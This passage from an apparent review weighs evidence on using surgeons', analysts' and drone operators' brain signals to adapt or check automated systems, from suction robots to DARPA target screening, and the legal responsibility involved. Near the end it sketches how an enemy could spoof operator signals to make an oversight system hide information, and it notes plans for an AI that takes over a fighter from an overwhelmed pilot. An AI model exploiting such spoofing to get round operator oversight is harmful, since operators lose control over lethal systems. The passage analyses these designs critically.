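Zander and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Task Load Detection with Electroencephalography*, suggest that a robot could respond to high workload by making the instruments move less for a given hand movement, keeping them out of critical anatomy, or taking over routine tasks. *Unraveling the Connection* (2025) likewise proposes that the robot adjust its level of autonomy.

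The system could also signal to colleagues when not to disturb the surgeon. Zander and colleagues cite an average of 13.5 interruptions while a surgeon is operating. *Dynamic patterns of communication and workload during cardiac surgery* lists talk unrelated to the case among the most frequent disruptions.

| What the system controls | Response to high workload | How the response could do harm |
|---|---|---|
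| Instrument movement | Scales movements down or blocks a danger zone | The instrument stops short of where the surgeon expects |
| Support tasks, such as suction | Robot takes over | The tool blocks the view or hits another instrument |
| AI guidance on images | Hides less important markings | The surgeon loses a marking that turns out to matter |
| Alarms | Delays minor ones | A minor alarm was the first sign of a serious fault |
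| Interruptions | Asks colleagues to wait | An urgent question arrives late |

Some of these changes don't need a brain signal. For example, a team can agree not to chat during a difficult step.

### How a stop or handover can injure the patient

When a surgical robot stops, the patient keeps breathing and bleeding. If an instrument is holding a torn vessel closed, releasing it restarts the bleeding, and freezing it in place may pull on tissue that moves with each breath. If a suction tool stops, blood can hide the site the surgeon needs to repair. A needless stop may therefore do nearly as much harm as the error it was meant to prevent, which makes the break-even rule for overrides much harder to satisfy.

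Handing over control is no easier. When a team cannot control bleeding during robotic surgery, the surgeon has to detach the robot and switch to open surgery. Barragan, Yang and colleagues note in *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* (2022) that this switch can raise the risk of infection and further operations. A false alarm that triggered the switch would expose the patient to those risks needlessly. A colleague at a second console could take over without detaching the robot, but would first need to know what each instrument was holding and what the surgeon was about to do.

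Even a mild response can be dangerous if it takes effect mid-movement. Suppose the instrument tip normally moves 1 cm for every 3 cm of hand movement, and the system changes this to 1 cm for every 5 cm when workload is high. The surgeon gets used to the new ratio, workload falls, and the system switches back. A 3 cm hand movement that would have moved the tip 6 mm now moves it 10 mm, which could be enough to hit an artery. A safer system would announce the change and make it only when the surgeon presses the clutch, which disconnects the hand controls so that the surgeon can reposition them.

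### Measuring workload in training tasks

Zander and colleagues recruited nine surgeons, eight of them still in training, at Imperial College London. The surgeons tied knots either by hand, as in open surgery, or with long instruments in a box that simulates keyhole surgery. In some sessions they also had to count high-pitched beeps. A technical failure ruined the first three EEG recordings, leaving usable data from six surgeons.

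The researchers trained a classifier for each surgeon to tell the two kinds of knot apart from one second of EEG, using the sessions with beeps. On the sessions without beeps, it was right 72.5% to 97.8% of the time, depending on the person. This is a stricter test than shuffling windows from one session, but the surgeons' own ratings suggest that the classifier was not measuring workload. Their average scores on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, out of 100, were:

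| | Open knot | Keyhole knot |
|---|---|---|
| Knot only | 17 | 49 |
| Knot and counting beeps | 51 | 68 |

The classifier learned to separate a workload of 51 from one of 68. A pure workload detector with a threshold between those values would have labelled both knots in the top row "low" and scored 50%. The classifier did much better, so it probably recognised the kind of knot. Zander and colleagues found that eye and muscle activity contributed to its output, and the two tasks require different movements. The researchers also leave open whether the classifier would transfer to other surgical tasks.

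Other researchers at Imperial have used fNIRS to study what happens under time pressure. In *Temporal stress in the operating room* (2017), 33 surgical residents stitched in a keyhole trainer, first at their own pace and then with two minutes per knot, or the reverse. Under time pressure, residents in their first four years tied weaker knots and made larger errors, and activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in attention, fell. Fifth-year residents also made larger errors, but their knots stayed strong and their prefrontal activity fell less. Modi, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Residents' Neural Signatures With Stress Resilience During Surgery*, report the same pattern across 330 stitching drills, with sustained activity in the residents who coped best and reduced activity in those who coped worst. Activity and technical performance also fell together when trainees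 had to answer unrelated clinical questions while stitching against the clock, according to Imperial College London's *How do surgeons’ brains respond to multitasking in the operating theatre?*

These results make it hard to decide when a system should offer help. According to *Optical neuroimaging and neurostimulation in surgical training and assessment*, experts show less prefrontal activity than novices on simple tasks such as knot-tying, presumably because they find the task easy. Low activity could therefore come from a relaxed expert or from a trainee who is no longer coping. A system that offered help only when activity was high would miss that trainee.

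Combining sensors may reduce the ambiguity. In *Identification of Cognitive Workload during Surgical Tasks with Multimodal Deep Learning*, Jin, Rubio-Solis and colleagues (2022) fed EEG, fNIRS and pupil size into two models in sequence. The first detected whether the surgeon was under any load, and the second graded that load across four surgical tasks.

### A suction robot that responds to workload

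The main closed-loop tests come from Purdue University, where Barragan and colleagues built a robot that sucks blood out of the surgeon's view. A bedside assistant usually does this job. A surgeon who does it from the console has to keep switching control between the suction tool and the main instruments.

The researchers first trained a workload detector on ten students, who passed a needle through a simulated body cavity. They labelled trials with bleeding "high workload" and trials without it "low workload". With 125 seconds of EEG and eye-tracking data, the detector was right 80% of the time, and it did almost as well with 25 seconds. An EEG-only detector, trained on eight people doing another task, reached 78% but needed 170 seconds of data. Its test was harder because the training and test data came from different days.

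In the closed-loop experiment, the robot started suction only when the detector indicated high workload. A camera system then located the largest pool of blood and guided the tool to it. The comparison was with participants who controlled the suction themselves. The paper describes eight students in its methods but gives results for ten people:

| | Robot suction | Manual suction |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 334 s | 486 s |
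| Switches between tools | 0.8 | 11.2 |
| Main instrument idle | 21% of the time | 48% |
| Workload rating, out of 60 | 23 | 35 |
| Workload index from EEG and eye tracking, 0 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Share of the image covered by blood | 14% | 13% |

The robot reduced the time taken by about 31%, and participants felt less burdened. But neither the workload index nor the amount of blood differed significantly. Barragan and colleagues suggest that the suction tool sometimes blocked the view and created new demands, which may explain why the index hardly changed.

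The experiment cannot show that the workload trigger helped, because the surgeon did not have to handle the suction, whatever triggered it. The best available comparison is with the group's earlier robot. *SACHETS* (Barragan, Chanci and colleagues, 2021) describes that robot, which used the camera to find blood, apparently without a brain trigger. Users finished 161 seconds faster with it than with manual suction, and it left less blood in view. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, but there is no sign that the workload trigger improved on the earlier robot.

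It might not, because the detector had learned to recognise workload caused by bleeding, which the camera could already detect. Waiting for the surgeon to become overloaded may also have let blood accumulate, which would fit the loss of the earlier robot's advantage. Barragan and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't tell bleeding from other causes of high workload.

The Purdue group tested a load-triggered suction tool again with 15 people (Yang, Layadi and colleagues, 2023, *Adaptive Human-Robotic Interaction for Robotic-assisted Surgical Settings*) and with nine surgical trainees (Yang, Barragan and colleagues, 2024, *An Adaptive Human-Robotic Interaction Architecture for Augmenting Surgery Performance*). In both studies, people performed better and reported less workload with the tool than without it. Both papers report a detection accuracy of 77.9% from ten earlier participants,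 so they probably used the same detector. Neither study shows whether the benefit came from the load trigger or from the suction itself, and comparing the tool with a human assistant would be more realistic than comparing it with a surgeon working alone.

Another closed loop adjusts the difficulty of robotic surgery training. In *A Novel Mental Workload-driven Adaptive Training Framework in Robotic Surgical Skill Acquisition*, ten people trained at a difficulty set by their brain activity and eye movements, and ten others directed their own training. The adaptive group finished faster and made fewer errors, which is more encouraging than van Weelden and colleagues' result with pilots. But people who direct their own training may choose exercises badly. A program that raised the difficulty after each good score would be a fairer comparison.

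### Heart rate, eye movements and instrument movement

Agarwal and colleagues report in their review that AI models estimating surgeons' workload from physiological signals are 65% to 79% accurate. That range is a better guide to what a working system might achieve than the 100% sensitivity to cognitive demand they report for EEG, because sensitivity doesn't measure false alarms.

Heart monitors are easier to wear than EEG caps, but they don't show what kind of demand a surgeon faces, and caffeine, exercise and even talking affect the readings. Traditional analysis of heart-rate variability, the variation in time between beats, is also slow because it needs at least five minutes of data. *An Open-Source, Interoperable Architecture for Generating Real-Time Surgical Team Cognitive Alerts* describes newer methods that work on much shorter recordings.

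Eye tracking made the Purdue detector much faster, but Barragan and colleagues did not report how well the detector worked without EEG. They also reduced the EEG to four numbers, averaged over all 32 electrodes, so the detector may have relied mostly on eye tracking.

A surgical robot can record its instruments' movements without extra sensors. In the suction experiment, the main instrument was idle for more than twice as long when the surgeon also handled suction, so idle time and tool switches might have worked as a trigger. Agarwal and colleagues object that movement data measure technical performance but not the mental effort behind it. An experienced surgeon may keep operating smoothly by trying harder, in which case a brain signal could give an earlier warning. They cite a study of remote surgery in which brain activity revealed the effects of a communication delay even when surgeons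 hadn't noticed their performance getting worse. That is a good argument for brain monitoring, though the robot could measure the delay directly.

### Recording surgeons during real operations

Researchers have recorded surgeons' brain activity during real operations, but there appears to be no published test in which those signals changed how a robot or an AI aid behaved during one. *Association between Functional Brain Network Metrics and Surgeon Performance and Distraction* used 128-channel EEG on three surgeons learning robotic urology, and discarded seven channels because of poor signal. *The Effect of a Physical and Psychological Warm Up* recorded EEG and muscle activity from ten consultants in a randomised comparison of ways to prepare for robotic operations. *Sensors for Continuous Monitoring of Surgeon's Cognitive Workload* (Kennedy-Metz, Dias and colleagues, 2020) used heart rate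 and near-infrared spectroscopy in cardiac surgery.

Readings from a simulator may not apply in the operating theatre. *The evaluation of cognitive workload associated with indocyanine green fluorescence angiography* (2026) studied surgeons interpreting images of a fluorescent dye that shows blood flow in the bowel. Twenty-two people took part in the simulation, and 11 of them also provided data from real operations. Interpreting the images was about as demanding as other steps, but workload was significantly higher in theatre than in the simulator on one measure. Heart-rate variability and fNIRS also gave partly different results, so whether a trigger activates could depend on which sensor the designer chose.

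EEG devices can also be uncomfortable and distracting, cause headaches and lose contact, according to Agarwal and colleagues, whereas surgeons generally find chest and wrist monitors comfortable. fNIRS tolerates movement better than EEG, though movement can still distort it. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* identifies sterility and dexterity as further constraints. A surgeon at the operating table cannot touch a slipped electrode without contaminating their gloves. This is easier in robotic surgery because the surgeon sits outside the sterile area, and Barragan and colleagues expect manufacturers to build sensors into the console.

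MBZUAI's *When surgeons wear AI* (2026) describes a system, presented in July 2026, that monitors surgeons but deliberately does not intervene. Olivier Oullier, a neuroscientist at the Abu Dhabi university, and the orthopaedic surgeon Sébastien Parratte use it to track brain activity, heart rate, breathing, eye movements and voice during live surgery. The results appear on a screen outside the surgeon's field of view, without alerts, which could distract the surgeon. This may make monitoring easier to accept, but a surgeon who is too busy to notice their own overload is unlikely to look at the screen. Oullier co-founded the company behind the technology, and the announcement gives no figures for complications or errors.

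Some ways of helping surgeons don't need a brain-signal decoder. Agarwal and colleagues describe 90-second stretching breaks that improved surgeons' self-reported focus without lengthening operations. Surgeons easily forget to take these breaks and need a reminder, which a clock could provide. *Action-grounded tissue affordance enables anticipatory auto-framing that lowers surgeon cognitive workload* (2026) instead uses AI to frame the camera view during keyhole surgery.

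### Whether less stress means better outcomes for patients

Faster stitching on a simulator matters to patients only if it leads to fewer complications. Agarwal and colleagues call the relationship between surgeons' workload and patient outcomes "essentially undocumented". The closest evidence is about stress, measured from heart activity, and it is mixed.

*The effects of stress on surgical performance* reports that a study of 23 weight-loss operations found more technical errors during stressed periods. A single surgeon performed all the operations. The errors may also have caused some of the stress, since making an error is itself stressful.

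*Association Between Surgeon Stress and Major Surgical Complications* (2025) reports 30-day outcomes for 793 operations by 38 surgeons in Lyon. Patients were less likely to have a major complication when the surgeon's heart signals indicated more stress than usual for that surgeon in the first five minutes of the operation (odds ratio 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.98). Differences in deaths and long intensive-care stays were not statistically significant.

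The researchers adjusted for the patient's risk and differences between surgeons, but the study still doesn't prove that stress protects patients. The upper end of the interval is also close to 1, the value that would mean no association. Still, moderate stress early in an operation may reflect alertness. If so, a system that tried to calm the surgeon whenever stress rose could make the operation less safe.

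The *SENSE* study, which received ethical approval in March 2026, is due to use fNIRS on surgeons during conventional and robotic joint replacements over almost five years, according to the UK Health Research Authority's summary. In cardiac surgery, *Monitoring of Perfusionists' Cognitive Load and Stress and Patients' Oxygen Delivery* (Dias, Kennedy-Metz and Rance, 2025) pairs the mental load of the staff who run the heart-lung machine with the oxygen reaching the patient. Oxygen delivery can be tracked throughout the operation, so it could reveal an effect of workload sooner than complications would. Testing whether a workload-triggered aid reduces complications would take far more than the 9 to 15 people in the suction experiments. Even the 793 operations in the Lyon study were too few to distinguish a large difference in complications from a very small one.

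## Military programmes: target screening, pilot monitoring and drone supervision

Unlike surgical robots, military image-search software makes many choices that an operator's brain signals could correct, because it picks out the parts of a scene that may contain a target. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has tested EEG as a check on those choices. It has also funded systems that monitor operators' workload and systems meant to let them command machines directly with their brain signals.

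### Sorting images by the viewer's brain response

Satellites photograph far more ground than analysts can search. DARPA (2008) described the goal of its Neurotechnology for Intelligence Analysts programme as using early neural signals to tell when the brain has seen an image of interest. The method works like this:

1. Software takes small pieces from a large picture. It may take only pieces that look suspicious, or cut up the whole area.
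2. A screen shows the pieces one after another in the same spot, about ten a second.
3. A classifier examines the EEG that follows each piece and scores how much it resembles the response to a recognised target.
4. The system keeps the pieces with high scores, and the analyst inspects them at normal speed.

At this pace, a button press comes too late and its timing varies too much to show which image the viewer meant. EEG responses are better timed, but those to successive images overlap. At 12 images a second, the 800 milliseconds of EEG after one image also contain the start of the responses to the next nine.

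Makeig (2007), in *Phase I Analysis Report for UCSD/SoCal NIA Team*, describes a test on three government image analysts, who searched satellite pictures for helipads. The software cut the whole area into about 16,700 clips and showed them in bursts of 49. After each burst, the analyst pressed a button to report whether it had contained a target. The researchers had trained the classifier for two of the analysts on aircraft, to check that it responded to recognition and not to a particular shape. The averages were:

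| | Ordinary search | Rapid viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 28 of 113 | 99 of 111 |
| Clips wrongly flagged | Not recorded | 3,054 |
| Time | 34 minutes | 41 minutes |

The ordinary search is a poor comparison for rapid viewing because it covered a different area, and Makeig suggests the instructions may have led the analysts to rush. One of them finished in 14 minutes. The time for rapid viewing also excludes the last step, when the analyst would have to inspect more than 3,000 flagged clips to find 99 targets.

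The EEG may not have produced the count of 99. The system flagged 5,242 clips for the first analyst, 1,962 for the second and 2,253 for the third. Each number is within two clips of a whole number of 49-clip bursts (107, 40 and 46). This suggests that the researchers counted every clip in each burst that the analyst reported with the button, because a classifier choosing clips one by one would be unlikely to produce such totals. If so, rapid viewing and a button were enough to find 89% of the targets and discard 81% of the clips.

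The EEG could still have helped identify which clip in a burst showed the target. In target bursts that the analyst had judged correctly, the area under the curve was 0.67, about the same as for the detector that supervised the Baxter robot.

The software showed the analysts everything, so there was no automated choice to check, and the EEG only monitored what they recognised. Professionals did a realistic version of their job, which puts the test on the fourth rung of the evidence ladder, but it provides much more evidence about rapid viewing than about EEG.

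The programme produced three prototypes, from Teledyne, Honeywell and a team involving Columbia University. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, had its analysts test them against the traditional method. According to AFCEA, a US association for military communications, the agency would then decide which, if any, to field.

In a later project for the same agency, HRL Laboratories' *HRL to Make SENSE of Analyst Neuro-Ergonomics*, an AI tool finds the objects and the analyst confirms them. Here the physiological sensors measure how the tool affects the analyst's mental state and work, which helps engineers judge how tiring the analyst's remaining work is.

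### The battlefield version

DARPA's Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, which ran from 2008, used an operator's EEG to check threats detected by software. DARPA wanted a portable device that could spot people and vehicles one to ten kilometres away. A 120-megapixel camera covered a 120-degree arc, and software picked out possible threats. An operator in an EEG cap then viewed the images at about ten a second. If the EEG contained a P300, the system treated the event as a threat.

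DARPA's announcement, *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012), reports that the full system recognised up to 91% of targets. The software alone raised 810 false alarms an hour, often for a passing bird or a swaying branch. Including an operator wearing an EEG cap reduced this to five an hour. Adding a commercial radar raised detection to 100%.

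The announcement gives these results "out of a total of 2,304 target events per hour". These were probably all the events that the system examined, most of them harmless, rather than only real threats. MIT Technology Review's *Sentry System Combines a Human Brain with Computer Vision* (2012) reports false-alarm rates of 35% for the software and 0.2% for the full system, which match 810 and 5 divided by 2,304. Neither account gives the number of real threats.

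Screening by the operator removed more than 99% of the software's false alarms. But DARPA didn't report how many real targets the software had found before this screening, so we can't tell how many were discarded. It also didn't report how well the operator would have done without the cap. The software raised a false alarm about every 4.4 seconds, slowly enough for a person to look at each image and reject it with a key.

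The best argument for EEG here is that it saves the operator time. An operator viewing ten images a second could get through 2,304 images in under four minutes, while one who spent two seconds on each would need more than an hour. A fair test would have compared the two methods on the same images, counting both missed threats and the minutes of attention each method required.

DARPA also argued that the P300 can reveal a threat the person has not consciously noticed. The published figures don't test this claim because they don't separate targets the operator noticed from those the operator missed.

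DARPA ran field tests in Arizona, Hawaii and California, but MIT Technology Review reported that the detection figures came from a participant who reviewed recorded footage in a simulated setting. Those figures belong on the third rung, as results of a closed-loop laboratory test. DARPA then passed the technology to the Army's Night Vision Lab, which transferred it to another laboratory rather than putting it into service.

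R&D World's *Computer Vision, Brain-computer Interface Speed Mine Detection* (2015) reports that researchers in San Diego also applied the approach to sonar, combining computer vision with EEG to find mines in images of the sea floor faster than existing methods.

### Augmented Cognition

In its Augmented Cognition programme, DARPA monitored operators and changed how machines presented information to them. One of its aims was to let one person do the work of two or three. After a first phase that tested 20 measures of mental state, four teams each built a closed-loop prototype. Morrison, Kobus and Brown (2006), in *DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress*, report these gains over working without the system's help:

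| Team leader | Task | Help under high load | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeywell | Soldier on foot | A belt gives directions by touch, and minor messages wait | 380% in avoiding the enemy, 100% in understanding messages |
| DaimlerChrysler | Driving while handling other information | Information moves between sound and screen, or waits | 72% to 108% |
| Lockheed Martin | Reassigning Tomahawk missiles to new targets | Minor alerts wait | 642% |
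| Boeing | Controlling several combat drones | A simpler map and cues to the most urgent task | 241% |

Gains this large imply that people did very badly without help. A 642% improvement means performance was 7.4 times the baseline. If Lockheed Martin's score was the share of missiles successfully reassigned, its 15 volunteers reassigned at most about 13% without help.

Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that in several cases it was unclear whether performance improved because help came at the right moment or because the automation and the interface were better. Boeing's system, for example, stepped in for an overloaded drone operator only if the physiological sensors indicated high load and the software also detected either a growing backlog of tasks or a new urgent target. The backlog alone might have been a good enough trigger.

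The same problem affects the accuracy figures. Boeing reported that its sensors identified the operator's state correctly 92% of the time, but it judged correctness by comparing their output with the list of pending tasks. At best, the sensors duplicated information already available in the simulator. The results also came from only a subset of Boeing's data.

Honeywell's team had a reason not to leave the help on permanently, since soldiers who always followed the belt would lose track of their surroundings. But a soldier could also switch the help on and off by hand.

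All four teams reached the third rung, but none of the systems entered operational use. DaimlerChrysler tested its system on public roads, with only five people. Fitting the sensors took about an hour per session, and calibration took another 10 to 45 minutes. In about one person in five, the relevant brain rhythms fell outside the frequency bands the software used. The teams also noticed that the rhythms seemed to shift within 40 minutes to three hours, so a system calibrated before a mission might need recalibrating during it.

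Morrison and colleagues nevertheless called this phase "an unqualified success". It did meet the programme's own standard, which required large gains over unaided performance. But the experiments were not designed to test whether the sensors were worth wearing, which the Army needed to know.

The Army continued the work after DARPA's programme ended. AFCEA's *Army Uses Advanced Systems to Understand What Soldiers Know* describes a display that showed commanders each soldier's state as a colour, with red for fully engaged and blue for "I'm numb". Henry Girolamo, who managed the effort, recalled that officials running the Army's future-soldier programme at first told him the technology was nice to have but not necessary. The focus later moved from combat to training, where researchers could check the readings against video and interviews. Before any deployment, experts still had to decide whether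 the readings were good enough to change how a commander communicated with team leaders.

### Monitoring pilots today

In November 2025, the Spanish Air Force recorded a pilot's EEG in a working F-18 fighter on the ground at Torrejón, near Madrid. According to El Español's *El Ejército del Aire trabaja en un "neurocasco" para monitorizar el cerebro*, the team first put the electrodes on a mannequin in a simulator, with the equipment switched on and then off, to find out how much interference the aircraft's electronics would cause. They then tested pilots in the simulator and finally in the aircraft, first with the engines off and then with them running as it taxied.

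The pilot wore an electrode cap under the helmet, a transmitter at the back of the neck and a tablet strapped to one leg that displayed the signals. The researchers varied the mental load with arithmetic tasks, from counting to 50 in threes to counting down from 300 in steps of 27. Juan Manuel Capellín, an air force major on the project, said that placing electrodes on a pilot's head was one of the most serious problems.

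According to Libertad Digital, the test proved that reliable brain signals can be captured in a working military aircraft. This is a useful engineering result, since vibration and electrical noise could have ruined the recording. But the test was at a very early stage. Neither outlet reports how accurately software could tell easy sums from hard ones, and nothing in the aircraft responded to the signals. A decoder trained on mental arithmetic might also fail during flight.

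The air force planned to repeat the procedure in flight during 2026 and eventually wants a "neuro-helmet" with built-in sensors. The helmet could send its readings to a team on the ground, who could change the mission or relieve the pilot. But the team could hardly help a pilot who became overloaded seconds before a collision.

The US Air Force is studying a slower kind of monitoring with Neurable, a company that sells headphones with EEG sensors in the fabric. According to Military Times, the $1.2 million project will compare brain activity with performance on mental tasks, for example with and without sleep deprivation. The researchers plan to fit the sensors into equipment such as helmets or ear protection. The system would alert wearers to significant changes in their brain activity, which the researchers hope will help them learn to adjust their behaviour. Neurable's co-founder expected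 development to finish within two years.

This project also uses the signal only to monitor a person, and it has no published results to place on the ladder. Fatigue is a sensible target because it lasts long enough for software to average out much of the noise in the EEG. To be useful, the alerts would need to predict poor performance better than the number of hours since the person last slept, which is easy to record.

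Reports from China are vaguer. *New BCI and neuromodulation technologies help military pilots combat mental fatigue* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, covers a November forum hosted by the Chinese air force's medical university. It describes a system that monitors trainee pilots' attention, workload and stress and scores their performance automatically. The article presents this as part of work on brain-computer interfaces, but the only inputs it names are eye tracking and unspecified physiological data. It also describes mild electrical brain stimulation to relieve pilots' fatigue between missions, which doesn't involve supervising a machine. The article gives no test results for the monitoring system or the stimulation, so neither can be placed on the ladder.

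### Commanding drones by brain activity

DARPA's Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme aimed to develop a portable interface that could read from and write to the brains of healthy service members without surgery (DARPA, 2018). Possible uses included controlling drones and cyber-defence systems. DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) named six organisations to lead the work, including Battelle, Rice University and Teledyne.

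DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* specifies a device that could read from and write to 16 separate channels within 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue, a cube about 2.5 millimetres wide, in 50 milliseconds. This spatial resolution is far finer than EEG can achieve. DARPA lists the programme as complete, but its page describes only goals and reports no measured performance.

NeuroDoctrine, a start-up founded in 2026, publicly demonstrated brain control with much simpler equipment. In Manchester in late September, an operator with his hands in his pockets directed three small commercial drones using an EEG headband. Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroDoctrine flew three drones with a thought. The test file is empty* (2026) explains that the operator triggers a pre-programmed task, which the drone's software carries out, rather than steering the drone himself.

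NeuroDoctrine's headband lets an operator control machines with brain signals, whereas the UK-funded drone experiments used EEG to judge whether an operator's answer was right. Zied Tayeb, NeuroDoctrine's founder, argues that fully autonomous systems can't be trusted with weapons and that the headband keeps a person involved. A button or a voice command would do that too. The headband's main advantage is that it leaves the hands free, but it doesn't show whether the operator is tired or has picked the wrong target.

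NeuroDoctrine claims on its website 98% accuracy, a delay of under 300 milliseconds and control of more than 500 machines by one operator. It has published no test data for these figures. Even if the accuracy figure is right, an operator who sent one command to each of 500 drones would send about ten wrong ones. The figure also means little without data on how many commands the operator can choose from and how often the headband triggers a task when the operator intends nothing.

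Calibration takes about six hours per person, much longer than the Augmented Cognition teams needed. Some commands reached the drones during the flight, but without data on errors, the flight doesn't count as evidence at any level. Academic groups have published more about similar systems. Nexithon Technologies cites a 2023 demonstration in Sydney in which a person used a dry-sensor headset to direct a four-legged robot with up to 94% accuracy.

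### Why demonstrations do not become fielded systems

In *Neuro-Secure Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026), the defence-technology consultant Laura Samso Pericon explains this record by arguing that the main obstacle is architectural and not purely technical. Researchers can estimate workload in controlled conditions, but the estimates are not robust enough for operational use. Automation that adapts to them lacks safe limits, the signals are not protected from attack as other parts of a weapon system are, and no common design connects the sensors to the mission.

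The paper proposes such a design for a person who supervises several uncrewed vehicles. Sensors record EEG, gaze, other physiological signals and behaviour, and software discards poor recordings. The software then estimates the operator's state and combines this with the risk of the mission and how much the operator relies on the automation. If the estimate is good enough, the system may simplify the display or suggest reassigning a task. It must never use brain data as direct authority for lethal or safety-critical action.

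An enemy who fed false signals into the system's workload estimate might make an alert operator appear overloaded, so that the system hides information the operator needs. An enemy could also cause real overload by flooding the operator with events. Samso Pericon therefore wants the software to authenticate the signals, check them against one another and return to a fixed display if something looks wrong.

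Development would go through three phases. The system would first only monitor the operator, then adapt the display and tasks within limits, and perhaps later accept deliberate commands or send signals to the brain. Before moving to the next phase, developers would have to show that the system works under movement, stress and noise, that operators don't trust it too much, and that it fails safely.

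Some of these safeguards are reasonable precautions with an unreliable sensor, but they would remove much of the reason for using EEG. The system would stop adapting when its sensors disagree, yet a brain signal is most valuable when it reveals a problem that the operator's behaviour doesn't. It would also stop adapting in safety-critical phases of a mission, when overload may be most likely and most dangerous.

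The architectural explanation also seems incomplete. Augmented Cognition connected sensors, estimates and automated help in working prototypes, but did not show whether the brain signal had improved anything. Better integration would not solve this problem if a count of pending tasks worked as well as the brain signal.

Samso Pericon's most useful proposal is to test the full system against a conventional interface and against workload aids that rely on gaze or behaviour. If brain data add no measurable benefit, the technology should, under this proposal, stay in research, training or monitoring. The paper reports no experiment of its own, so the architecture has not reached any rung, but none of the military programmes described here has published such a comparison either.

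## Responsibility, consent and law when brain data is part of oversight

Samso Pericon rules out using brain data as direct authority for lethal action. Even under that rule, an operator's brain signals could delay or cancel a strike, and someone would have to take responsibility for the consequences.

### An approved strike and a recorded doubt

Suppose the AI on an armed drone marks a lorry as a rocket launcher, and the operator presses "approve". A decoder classifies the operator's EEG from just before the press as typical of a wrong decision. In one case, the system fires anyway, and the lorry turns out to have been carrying a family. In another, the system cancels the strike because of the decoder's output, and the lorry turns out to be a launcher, which then fires on a town.

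If the system doesn't use the decoder's output, the strike is the operator's decision. The brain response doesn't prove that the operator knew the lorry was harmless. But the people who designed and approved the system also chose to have the software compute a warning and withhold it from the one person who could act on it. That choice is defensible only if the decoder was too unreliable to be useful.

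If the system cancels a strike because of the decoder's output, nobody decided to cancel that strike, and the operator had decided to carry it out. The engineer who set the decoder's threshold months earlier and the commander who accepted it are mainly responsible for the strikes the system wrongly cancels. It would be unfair to blame the operator for a brain response they did not choose and could not suppress.

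An operator's brain response could arguably count as human judgement, since experienced people often sense that something is wrong before they can explain why. Yasmin Afina (2019) points out in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology* that people use gut feelings in life-and-death decisions, though she warns against relying on them alone. But a person can question and discard a gut feeling, whereas a decoder may act on the brain response before the person has that chance.

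The brain response is better treated as evidence about the operator's judgement, like a shaky voice. It becomes part of a judgement once the operator learns of it and decides whether to continue. If there is time, a system that pauses and shows the warning would therefore leave the decision with the operator. Afina also wants users to have an unconditional power to override the technology, which should include overruling the decoder.

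### Doubt and intent under the laws of war

Anna Gielas, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, wrote about military brain-computer interfaces on the Red Cross's law and policy blog in August 2025. She argues that decoding brain signals makes it harder to establish why a weapon killed someone by accident. The user may have intended the action, the device may have malfunctioned, or the software may have misread ambiguous brain activity. Legal scholars also worry about who is responsible for subconscious acts, because the system could react to brain activity the soldier is unaware of.

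These problems are most serious when brain activity can fire a weapon. If the decoder can only pause or cancel a strike, the operator still has to approve each one deliberately. But a recording of the operator's brain signals could complicate the question of what the operator knew. War crimes generally require intent and knowledge, and Afina asks how brain interfaces will affect how this mental element is assessed. A prosecutor might present a decoder's reading of "doubt" as proof that the operator knew the target was civilian.

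The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds most countries but not the United States, requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when they are in doubt. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The protocol does not settle whether a decoder's output counts as doubt. An operator would have to weigh a warning on the screen like any other information, but a logged score that nobody could see at the time is harder to classify.

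Gielas also discusses proposals for new rules. Countries could ban only the riskiest devices, such as implants, or ban brain interfaces from directly controlling weapons. A 1995 protocol set a precedent by banning lasers specifically designed to blind people but not other military lasers. Governments could also tie funding to requirements such as rigorous trials. Oversight boards could then certify devices shown to reduce harm to civilians, with faster regulatory approval as an incentive. No such board yet exists for military brain interfaces.

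### Does brain-based supervision weaken human control?

In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, Christian Enemark of the University of Southampton argues against using brain-computer interfaces to supervise armed drones. He considers a fighter pilot who oversees up to five AI-enabled drones flying nearby. To have meaningful control, the pilot must be able to override the AI in time to prevent harm, for instance when it mistakes an airliner for an enemy aircraft. Enemark accepts that a brain interface might speed up such an intervention, because the brain reacts faster than the body, but argues that two harms would outweigh this benefit.

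The first harm is to captured pilots, who normally stop being legitimate targets once they are disarmed. But if a surgical implant still connected a pilot to an armed drone, the captors might reasonably see a continuing threat and kill the pilot or remove the implant by force. They might also harm pilots without implants because they suspect them of having one.

This objection is weak against the systems tested so far. An operator can take off an EEG cap, and a prisoner could not order a strike through a decoder that can only pause one. The objection would be stronger if air forces adopted implants, because captors could not easily tell what a particular implant did.

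Enemark's other objection is that the interface could weaken the pilot's moral agency. If a drone's AI sent information straight into the pilot's brain, the pilot might feel at one with the AI, and the idea of overriding it would stop making sense. He applies this to devices worn on the head as well as implants. But the argument depends on sending information into the brain, and EEG and fNIRS only record brain activity.

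In *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, Lukasz Kamienski raises a similar concern about devices that both monitor and stimulate the brain. Soldiers might not know what the software had inferred or how it had adjusted their thinking. Responsibility could then spread across the soldier, the commander and the manufacturer, making it hard to hold any of them to account.

If a system only records brain signals, operators may still check targets less carefully because they expect the decoder to catch their mistakes, which would be a form of automation bias. Brain monitoring can also be designed to take control away from people. Enemark cites reported plans for the Tempest fighter, in which helmet sensors would monitor the pilot's brain and the AI could take over if the pilot was overwhelmed or unconscious. That could save the aircraft, but the AI could take over the flying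 without also controlling the weapons.

### The case that it strengthens control

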